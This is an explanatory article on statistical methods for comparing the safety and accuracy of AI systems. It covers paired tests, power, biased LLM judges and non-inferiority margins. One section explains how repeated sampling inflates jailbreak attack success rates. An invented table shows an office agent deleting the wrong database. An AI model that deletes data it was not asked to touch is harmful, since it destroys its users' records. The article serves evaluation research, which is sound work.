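# Comparing the Safety and Accuracy of AI Systems with Small, Dependent and Context-Sensitive Evaluations

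## Background: comparing two systems through their losses

An evaluation of an AI system is a set of test situations and a rule for scoring what the system does in them. People use evaluations mostly to compare systems. A developer may want to know whether a new version is safer than the old one, and a hospital may want to know which of two assistants gives fewer dangerous answers. Suppose two systems face the same 120 safety scenarios, and system A fails on 15 of them and system B on 9. B did better on these scenarios, but it may just have been lucky, so the result doesn't by itself show that B is safer in general.

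Statisticians and econometricians developed most of the tools for this problem long before language models existed, but AI researchers often don't use them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Cases, losses and the loss differential

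A *system* is everything that produces the response, including the model, prompt, tools, sampling settings and safeguards. Changing the system prompt therefore makes a new system, even if the model stays the same. A *case* is one item of an evaluation, such as a question, a scenario or a task that takes an agent many steps. A *loss* is a number for how bad a system's result on a case was. The simplest loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and its average is the failure rate.

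Losses can be finer than that. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored answers to 60 medical scenarios from 0 to 3 for dangerous content and from 0 to 4 for leaving out needed information. GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus on dangerous content, averaging 0.09 to Claude's 0.16, but worse on omissions, averaging 1.13 to 0.79, partly because the scoring counted its empty replies as complete omissions. Which system does better therefore depends on the loss chosen, and no statistical test can settle which loss a hospital should care about.

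The *loss differential* is system A's loss minus system B's loss on the same case, so positive values favour B. Six invented cases show how it works:

| Case | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A user asks how to stop a sedative overnight | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2. An agent finds a stranger's password in a log file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. A web page contains hidden instructions for the agent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
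| 4. A user wants a private person's home address | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5. A manager tells the agent to backdate an invoice | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 6. A user with chest pain asks for a diet plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differentials average 1/6. Both systems fail case 3, so it adds nothing to the comparison. With a 0-or-1 loss, a case favours one system over the other only if it is a *discordant case*, meaning that one system fails and the other does not. Over all 120 scenarios, the average differential is (15 − 9)/120 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points in B's favour.

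### Why pairing helps

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different draw would have given different totals. The standard error measures how much an average typically varies from one draw to the next, and it is the square root of the average's variance. If the two systems face separate sets of cases, their variances simply add up. In a *paired comparison* both systems face the same cases, and a covariance term comes off:

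$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar L_A-\bar L_B)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L_A)+\mathrm{Var}(L_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(L_A,L_B)}{n}$$

Here $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the two losses on a case, the bars mark averages, and $n$ is the number of cases. The covariance is positive when the systems tend to fail on the same cases, which is common because some cases are hard for almost every system. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, likens an unpaired comparison to exams from two different years, where the better mark may only reflect an easier exam. If the two losses have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Doubling the number of cases would have the same effect, but pairing needs no extra cases.

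In the example of the 120 scenarios, the totals 15 and 9 fit very different overlaps:

| Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 9 | 4.1 | −3.0 to 13.0 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 2.6 | −0.1 to 10.1 | 0.054 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 | 0.012 |

The difference is 5 points in every row. Someone who has only the two totals, and must treat them as if they came from separate sets of cases, gets a standard error of 3.9 points whatever the overlap. So a report that gives only failure rates withholds the information that decides how strong the evidence is. (The intervals and p-values in the table use a normal approximation, which is rough with so few discordant cases; exact tests avoid it.)

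Pairing reduces the noise from which cases happen to enter the evaluation. Scores also vary because a language model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time, and averaging several answers per case reduces this noise. For a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, Wang reports that another model's score must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual threshold of significance without pairing. The required difference falls to 8 points with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging. Wang also found that varying answers typically add more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of cases does. This evidence all comes from tests of correctness and may not carry over to safety scores.

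### Tests, errors and intervals

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*. In this comparison, the null hypothesis is that the two systems have the same average loss over the whole pool of possible cases, so the expected loss differential is zero. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true.

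People often misread p-values. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations of p-values and related statistics, and two of them matter most for comparisons of AI systems. The first is to read the 0.054 in the table's middle row as a 5.4% probability that the systems are equally safe. The calculation assumes that they are, so it can't also give the probability that they are. The second is to read the 0.22 in the top row as evidence that the systems are equal. A true difference of 10 points would fit those data just as well as a true difference of zero.

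Analysts usually fix a threshold in advance, by convention 0.05, and declare a difference when the p-value falls below it. The *size* of such a test is the probability of declaring a difference when there is none, and it should equal the threshold. Its *power* is the probability of declaring a difference when one of a given magnitude exists. Suppose the true failure rates are 12.5% for A and 7.5% for B. With a separate set of 120 cases for each system, the power is about 25%, so about three in four evaluations would miss this fairly large difference. With one shared set of 120 cases and the overlap of the middle row, the power is about 49%. To reach the common target of 80%, the evaluators would need about 560 cases per system without pairing, or about 250 with it.

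A 95% *confidence interval* contains every value of the difference that a test at the 0.05 threshold would not reject. It is usually more informative than the p-value because it shows how large or small the difference might plausibly be. *Coverage* is how often intervals built by a given method contain the true value over many repetitions. It is a property of the method and gives little information about any single interval, which either contains the true value or does not.

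A confidence interval's actual coverage can be well below its nominal level. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 67% of the time. Readers also misinterpret intervals. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, but a high proportion still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

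### Many comparisons at once

Suppose two systems are equally safe in each of ten categories of harm, and an analyst tests each category separately for a difference. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* shows that this chance rises to 54% with fifteen tests. An analyst who publishes only the category with a significant result would then be reporting a difference that does not exist.

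The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each must reach a p-value of 0.005 or less. The chance of any false finding is then at most ten times 0.005, or 0.05, even when the tests are not independent. The correction is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, although *Etymologia* (2015) notes that it was first attributed to Olive Jean Dunn. Critics call the correction too conservative, and it does reduce power. In the paired example above, a threshold of 0.005 cuts the power from 49% to 19%, even if every category has 120 cases of its own.

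### Where the approach came from

Economists ran into the same problem with forecasts. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives the example of two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from bond prices. The survey's mean squared error is 1.80 and the bond market's is 1.92. One forecast will have the lower error in any given sample, so the survey may be more accurate or merely lucky. The two forecasts are also produced in completely different ways, and neither has to come from a statistical model that an outsider could inspect.

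Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, compare such forecasts using only the difference in their losses. The user can choose almost any loss function, including one that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The user then subtracts one forecast's loss from the other's in each period and tests whether the mean of this loss differential is zero. The test's assumptions concern only the differential, not how the forecasts were produced. Subtraction can also remove some awkward features of the data. If a turbulent period raises both losses by the same amount, the differential does not change, much as a hard scenario that both AI systems fail leaves their comparison unchanged. Because losses in neighbouring periods are often correlated, the Diebold-Mariano statistic divides the mean differential by a standard error that allows for this correlation.

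Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, published a first version of the idea as a discussion paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. *Econometrica* then rejected the work with a quarter-page report that, as Diebold recalls, expressed bewilderment that anyone would care about the subject. The method has since become a standard forecasting tool. It does not depend on where a forecast comes from, which also makes it attractive for AI, where an outside evaluator often sees a system's responses but not its weights or safeguards.

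### Why safety evaluations are small

Forecasters can often wait for more data, but safety evaluators have to pay for it, and expert judgment is a large part of the cost. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. Such specialised benchmarks often have only tens to hundreds of cases per task. Gringras, a physician, wrote all 60 scenarios of *IatroBench* against clinical guidelines, and two physicians then graded 100 answers to check the automated judge. More money does not entirely solve the problem, because expert assessments differ and often cover only narrow settings, as *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports for medicine.

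Agents are expensive to evaluate for a different reason. A single task can take dozens of steps, and each step calls the model at least once. At the June 2026 prices collected in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one pass over the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, depending on the model, and one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost up to $2,270. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs. A comparison needs a pass for each system, and averaging over repeated runs, which greatly increases power in Wang's figures, multiplies the cost again.

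Some harms are so rare that even a long evaluation contains few of them. If one system causes harm on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, then 250 prompts will produce, on average, two or three failures from the first and one or two from the second. With a separate set of prompts for each system and the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the power to detect this difference is about 10% with 250 prompts per system and about 47% with 2,100. Reaching 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per system. When the harm is rarer still, even a result with no failures is weak evidence of a lower harm rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% and finds that a system with the higher rate is 77% as likely as one with the lower rate to get through 520 prompts without a failure. Rare failures matter because they add up in deployment. Jones,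 Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may respond safely throughout a small beta test and still give out dangerous information over billions of requests.

### Few cases, dependent cases, changing rankings

Having few cases is itself a problem, because the usual formulas for standard errors and intervals rely on large samples. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using these formulas with fewer than a few hundred cases, where they usually understate the uncertainty.

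It also leads to dependence between cases. Evaluators who cannot collect more cases tend to make more from the ones they have, with templates, paraphrases or several questions about one document. Bean and colleagues found that 47.5% of the benchmarks they reviewed used synthetic examples to increase their size. A formula that treats ten rewordings of one request as ten independent cases will give an interval that is too narrow. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumed independent cases. Consecutive agent tasks in the same run can also be correlated, for much the same reason as forecasts in neighbouring months.

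Which system is better may also depend on the context, and adding more cases would not remove this difficulty. In one set of ten agent scenarios from *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), the model with the highest overall rate of harmful actions had the lowest rate on one of the ten. The size of the gap between two systems can also change with context. Gringras gave models the same clinical problems as a patient's question and as a doctor's consultation. An independent judge model scored Llama 4 as leaving out more for patients than for doctors, by 0.83 points on the four-point scale, while for Claude Opus the difference was only 0.06. The loss differential between those two models therefore depends heavily on which kind of question the evaluation uses. Forecasters see the same pattern in the business cycle, where one method may do better in booms and another in recessions. For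 such cases, Diebold suggests regressing the loss differential on variables that might explain it, rather than only testing whether its average is zero.

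## What the claim that one system is safer asserts

"System B is safer than system A" is a claim about the average loss differential over a set of cases, but evaluators often don't say which cases. They may mean that B has the lower average loss on the cases in the evaluation, on the wider population those cases came from, or on whatever people use the system for next year. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

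### These cases, similar cases or future use

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a system's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its accuracy across all questions like them. An example from Wang shows how much the two can differ. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, so B is certainly better on these 100 questions. But A could easily do better on another 100 questions of the same kind, because a score near 50 typically changes by about 5 from one draw of questions to the next.

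The standard errors in the background section treat the cases as a random draw, so they fit the claim about the population. They are too large for the claim about the fixed cases, where only the variation in a system's answers matters. The choice between these claims can determine whether a difference is significant. According to NIST's announcement *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but not in generalized accuracy.

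Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar gap on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, gives intervals that reflect only variation between repeated runs of those tasks. These intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

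A claim about fixed cases is sometimes the right one, for example if a regulator publishes a list of attacks that every system must withstand. But people who choose a system usually care about cases that nobody has written yet, and those may not resemble the benchmark. Suppose A fails on 2% of ordinary requests and 20% of adversarial ones, while B fails on 4% and 10%. An evaluation with equal numbers of each gives failure rates of 11% for A and 7% for B. If only 5% of requests in deployment are adversarial, the rates become 2.9% for A and 4.3% for B. Adding more cases in the same mix would make the evaluators more confident that B is safer, even though A would fail less often in deployment. They need either a mix that matches the expected use or separate results for each kind of request, which they can weight by how common each kind is.

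### Models, methods and forecasts

Forecasters have long argued about a related ambiguity. A forecasting model has parameters, and the forecaster has to estimate them from limited data. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, developed tests that compare models at their ideal parameter values, meaning the values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, objected that nobody forecasts with ideal parameters. They compare *forecasting methods* instead, and a method includes the model, the way of estimating it and the choice of data to estimate it from. (They also let the comparison depend on what the forecaster knows beforehand, which a later section covers.)

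A small example shows that the two approaches can favour different systems. Suppose a quantity varies around a constant mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss is the squared error. Forecaster A always predicts zero. Forecaster B predicts the average of the last $R$ observations. The expected loss differential, A's loss minus B's, is then

$$\mu^2 \ \text{ at ideal parameters, but } \ \mu^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{R} \ \text{ in actual use.}$$

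The term $\sigma^2/R$ is the extra loss from estimating the mean. With $\mu=0.1$, $\sigma=1$ and $R=25$, the differential is +0.01 at ideal parameters, which favours B, and −0.03 in use, which favours A. A therefore makes the better forecasts even though B has the better model. An economist who wants to know how the world works may care about the model, but anyone who relies on the forecasts should care about their actual losses.

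Diebold took a third position in his 2015 retrospective article, insisting that the Diebold-Mariano test compares forecasts, not models. He argued that researchers who want to compare models can usually do better with methods that use all the data. In a comment on the article, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) pointed out that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as those from surveys, because these are scarce. Most users have applied it to forecasts from models they estimated themselves.

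Taking the forecasts as given leaves some technical problems unsolved. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, constructed a counterexample to claims by Diebold and by Giacomini and White that the test statistic is approximately normal in large samples. In the counterexample, the null hypothesis is true, but the statistic grows without limit.

The example above shows how this can happen. Let $\mu=0.2$, so that $\mu^2$ and $\sigma^2/R$ are both 0.04 and the two methods are equally good on average. Now suppose B estimates the mean once and never updates the estimate. If the estimate happens to be 0.3, B's forecasts are better than A's by 0.03 on average in every later period. If it happens to be 0.5, they are worse by 0.05. Either way, a long enough evaluation will correctly find a significant difference between these particular forecasts, but it would be wrong to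 conclude that one method is better, because the two are equally good on average over many possible estimation samples.

West's approach can correct for estimation noise, but the analyst needs to know the model, the estimator and the size of the estimation sample, which outsiders rarely do. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) offers a test that doesn't require this information. The test averages the loss differential over short moving windows, takes the largest of these averages in absolute value, and compares it with a threshold from extreme value theory. When a window is short relative to the estimation sample, ordinary sampling noise is much larger than the error from estimation. Applied to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the test showed that the professionals typically beat simple statistical methods mainly in recessions and did about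 equally well in calmer times. The test needs a long record in time order, so it suits the monitoring of a deployed system better than a set of 120 unordered scenarios.

### Frozen weights, updates and memory

A language model with frozen weights is much like forecaster B with an estimate that never changes. This simplifies most safety decisions. The hospital in the background section is choosing between two finished systems, weights included, so its comparison doesn't need to account for ideal parameter values or noise from training.

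The noise matters again if the claim is about a training method. A developer might say that one kind of safety training produces safer models than another, and support this by comparing one model of each kind on 10,000 cases. That many cases can show very precisely which of these two models is safer. But each training run counts as a single observation for the claim about training, so the developer has only two observations and can't tell whether the result would hold if the models were trained again with different random seeds.

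Updates cause a different problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that providers update models without changing their names and that businesses fine-tune them for special tasks. It cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A system with an updated model is a new system, so a comparison made before the update is evidence about the old one.

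Even identical weights can behave differently under different settings. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes an experiment that fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on mixes of correct and harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, a model whose training data was three-quarters harmful behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A comparison made with reasoning on would therefore have misled an operator who turns it off to save money.

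If an agent keeps notes between tasks, its loss on the fortieth case may depend on the previous thirty-nine, and running the cases in a different order could change the result. Evaluators can erase the agent's memory before each case, but then their claim covers only an agent that starts with an empty memory. Or they can treat a whole sequence of tasks as one case, which is closer to real use but leaves them with far fewer cases.

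### How the loss can reverse a ranking

The result can still depend on the loss after the evaluators choose the systems and the cases. The following results for two office agents are invented. Minor failures have severity 1, and the one disastrous failure has severity 10.

| Case | Severity, A | Severity, B | Differential by failure count | Differential by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invite three colleagues to a meeting | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
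| 2. Summarise a thread that contains salaries | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 3. Book a trip within a budget | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Share a folder with a supplier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Clear old records from a test database | 0 | 10 | −1 | −10 |
| 6. Answer an email with a fake invoice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | +2 | −7 |

Which system is safer depends on whether failures are compared by number or by severity. B is safer by number, with two failures to A's four, but A is safer by severity because B deleted the wrong database in case 5.

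People rarely agree on exactly how much worse a disaster is than a minor failure, but they may not need to. If the disaster counts as $w$ minor failures, A's total is 4 and B's is $1+w$, so the ranking changes at $w=3$. Anyone who thinks deleting a customer database is more than three times as bad as misdirecting an invitation should prefer A on these results. Reporting this break-even weight is more useful than defending a weight of 10. Severity scores do make the totals noisier, because a single case can dominate, as it does here, and another draw of six cases might not include it. The remedy is to collect more cases of the serious kind rather than to count all failures equally.

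### When the judge makes mistakes

Many evaluations use another language model, the *judge*, to decide whether a response is a failure. Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. If a system's true failure rate is $r$, the judge will on average report a rate of

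$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot r+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-r).$$

If the judge has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on both systems, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. As long as the judge is better than chance, the reported difference has the right sign, but it is smaller than the true one. For example, a judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 turns a true difference of 5 points into 3.

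Judge errors can easily hide a difference in rare harms. Suppose A fails on 1% of cases and B on 0.5%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The reported failure rates will be about 5.9% for A and 5.4% for B, and most of the reported failures will be false alarms. If the false positive rate were 0.06 for B alone, B's reported failure rate would be about 6.4%, and A would appear safer.

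A judge whose error rates differ between two systems can also make equally vulnerable systems appear different. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which attacks succeed half of the time on both systems and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. Its labels nonetheless give success rates of 46% and 60%, because the mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on one system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other.

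Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that an LLM judge reversed the ranking of two models in real data. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). On mathematics questions the two models were practically tied, but the same judge put Gemma 4.6 points behind, with an interval that also excluded zero.

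A judge may treat two systems differently for several reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) grades systems relative to one another, which removes judge error common to all of them, but warns that error may also vary with the length and format of responses. *A Calibrated Instrument* argues that a judge's biases cancel when it rates the same model before and after a change. This holds for a constant bias, but by the formula above even a perfectly consistent judge understates the change, and fine-tuning may alter the style of the answers along with their safety.

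#### Correcting the judge

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) shows how to use an imperfect judge to certify that one system's failure rate is below a tolerance. People label a small set of responses, and the judge labels the same set and a much larger one. Evaluators use the small set to estimate the judge's true and false positive rates. They use these rates to calculate the failure rate the judge would report for a system exactly at the tolerance, then subtract a margin for uncertainty. They certify the system if the judge's reported failure rate on the large set is below this threshold.

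Their simulations use a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose 20 of the 100 human-labelled responses are failures and the estimated TPR and FPR are 0.9 and 0.1. The converted tolerance is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 30%. With a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a system, the margin is about 5 percentage points, so the judge must report failures in less than 25% of responses. That corresponds to a true failure rate of about 18.7%. With the 100 human labels alone, the observed failure rate would have to be below about 17.9%, so the 10,000 judge labels barely make certification easier. About 98% of the remaining variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which more judge labels would not reduce.

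Feng and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which the judge helps. In this example, a judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 would not meet it, so the evaluators would do better to use only the human labels. The experiments, on two data sets of toxic comments and one of model responses, broadly confirmed the theory. They also showed that *prediction-powered inference*, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge's labels mainly to reduce noise, typically has more power.

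A comparison needs human labels for both systems. Fiedler tried estimating the judge's error rates on one model and using them for both, which takes less labeling, but this correction made the biology result worse, moving it from −12.7 to −33.0 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model gave the right sign but overshot, at +14.9 points. No correction is very reliable when the judge does little better than chance, as this one did on Gemma's biology answers.

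The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. Messing collected four models' responses to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had 141 responses after exclusions. Three judge models rated each response, with five wordings of the instructions and eight repetitions. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate. Judges' disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%, and their different reactions to the wording added 12.4%. The wording itself contributed less than 0.5%.

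An interval that ignores all this can be much too narrow. In Messing's safety and political-ideology data, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small. More cases make the problem worse, because the interval shrinks around one judge's answer. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval fell to 78% with 2,000 comparisons. Using three judges and three wordings on the safety data would cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost. The full design would cut it by only another 5% for 120 times the cost.

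These figures are for an average safety rate, not a difference between two systems. A judge that is equally strict with both systems affects the difference much less than the average. The comparison is distorted when a judge is stricter with one system than with the other, and Messing notes that his analysis does not measure this tendency.

### Comparing attack success rates

In red teaming, people or programs attack a system to make it misbehave, and the *attack success rate* is the share of harmful goals they achieve. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. If two systems are tested in different exercises, both exercises must therefore use the same kinds of harmful goals and the same definition of success, give attackers the same resources and number of attempts,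 and use a judge that is equally accurate on both systems.

Exercises often differ in the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks on Llama 2. The apparently stronger attack counted as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the other attack had only one response per goal. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each, at a setting that makes responses very random, they counted a success on 83% of the prompts. The best specialised attack in another study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

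The number of attempts can reverse a ranking of systems. Suppose every harmful request has a 2% chance of succeeding against system A on each attempt, while system B always complies with 10% of requests and never with the rest. With one attempt per request, the success rates are 2% for A and 10% for B, so A looks safer. With 100 attempts, A's rate rises to 87% while B's stays at 10%. The first comparison is relevant to casual misuse and the second to a persistent attacker.

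The goals also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published study and found only one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such prompts may mean only that the system is helpful.

### Safer, no worse, or not shown to differ

Developers often want to show only that a new version, which may be cheaper or more capable, is no less safe than the old one. Finding no significant difference does not show this, as the background section explained. If the old version, A, and the new version, B, are both tested on 300 cases and each fails 15 that the other passes, the observed difference is zero, but B could still be about 3 percentage points worse.

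*Superiority* means that the expected loss differential is above zero. *Non-inferiority* means that it is above $-m$, where $m$ is a margin that the evaluators fix before they see the results. To show non-inferiority, they test the null hypothesis that B is worse by $m$ or more, and reject it if the lower limit of the interval for the differential is above $-m$. This test puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a small or careless evaluation leads to no claim instead of a reassuring one. With 20,000 cases, 10% of them discordant, an observed differential of −1 percentage point has a 95% interval from about −1.4 to −0.6. B is then significantly less safe than A and also non-inferior with a 2-point margin.

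The required number of cases follows from the share of discordant cases, $p$. If the systems are truly equal, the differential is +1 on half of the discordant cases, −1 on the other half and 0 everywhere else, so its variance is $p$ and the standard error of its average is $\sqrt{p/n}$. A one-sided 5% test requires the observed average to be at least 1.645 standard errors above $-m$. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true value of zero must lie a further 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. Setting $m$ equal to 2.487 standard errors gives

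$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p}{m^2}=\frac{6.18\times 0.10}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}550$$

for 10% discordant cases and a margin of 2 points. The number changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Margin (points) | Discordant cases | True difference | Paired cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | none | 1,550 |
| 2 | 5% | none | 770 |
| 2 | 20% | none | 3,090 |
| 1 | 10% | none | 6,180 |
| 5 | 10% | none | 250 |
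| 2 | 10% | B better by 1 point | 690 |
| 2 | 10% | B worse by 1 point | 6,180 |

By the same formula, 120 cases with 10% discordant support a margin no smaller than about 7 points. Few people would accept a new version that might be 7 points less safe. Even 2 points may be too generous if the harm is rare, since a system that now fails on 1% of cases could be replaced by one that fails on 3% and still be within the margin. Evaluators should base the margin on how much harm people would tolerate, not on how many cases they can run.

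Judge error is especially dangerous for claims that a system is no worse, because it pulls differences towards zero and can make such claims easier to support. Suppose B is truly 3 points worse and the judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 on both systems. The reported difference will average 1.8 points, so with enough cases B will pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. The same error makes it harder to show that a system is safer.

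## Small evaluation sets and rare failures

Most of the intervals and sample sizes so far rely on the normal approximation, which treats an average over many cases as following a bell curve. As the background section noted, this approximation is unreliable for small sets, and it works worst when failures are rare, which is often when they matter most. The alternatives below are mostly decades old and easy to compute. They assume that cases are independent; later sections cover correlated cases.

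### Why the normal approximation fails

Suppose a system fails on $k$ of $n$ cases, so its observed failure rate is $\hat r=k/n$. The usual 95% interval for the true rate is

$$\hat r\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}.$$

This formula estimates the noise from the observed failure rate. If no case fails, $\hat r$ is zero, so the square root is also zero and the interval has no width. Taken literally, that interval would mean that 50 cases without a failure prove the system never fails. With one, two or three failures in 50 cases, the interval has some width, but its lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a failure rate. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems for real models on a LangChain benchmark of 20 tool-use tasks.

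Zero-width intervals can be common. If the true failure rate is 1%, a set of 100 cases contains no failures 37% of the time. The interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate at most 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage more generally by simulating evaluations with known true accuracies. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one they generated 200 evaluations at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases). The nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 cases, and less often with smaller sets. These figures are averages over accuracies from 0 to 1, most of which are far from the extremes, so the 63% above is a better guide for a system that rarely fails.

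### Intervals for small sets

The *bootstrap* avoids the formula by drawing new sets of $n$ cases from the observed ones, with replacement, and taking the middle 95% of the resulting failure rates. But if all 50 observed cases are clean, every resample is too, so the interval again has zero width. In the simulations, the bootstrap's coverage was also well below the nominal level, even with 10,000 resamples.

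The *Wilson interval* still uses a normal approximation, but calculates the noise from each candidate rate $r$ instead of from the observed one. It contains every $r$ that satisfies

$$(\hat r-r)^2\le \frac{1.96^2\,r(1-r)}{n}.$$

With no failures, this reduces to $r\le 1.96^2/(n+1.96^2)$, or 7.1% for 50 cases.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a failure rate only if, at that rate, the chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed, or the chance of seeing at most that many, is 2.5% or less. Its coverage is at least 95% and often higher, which makes the interval wider than necessary.

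A *Bayesian interval* starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before anyone sees the data. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Observing $k$ failures in $n$ trials updates it to a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, a property many people wrongly attribute to confidence intervals.

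| 95% interval | No failures in 50 cases | Two failures in 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0% | −1.4 to 9.4% |
| Wilson | 0 to 7.1% | 1.1 to 13.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 7.1% | 0.5 to 13.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.05 to 7.0% | 1.2 to 13.5% |

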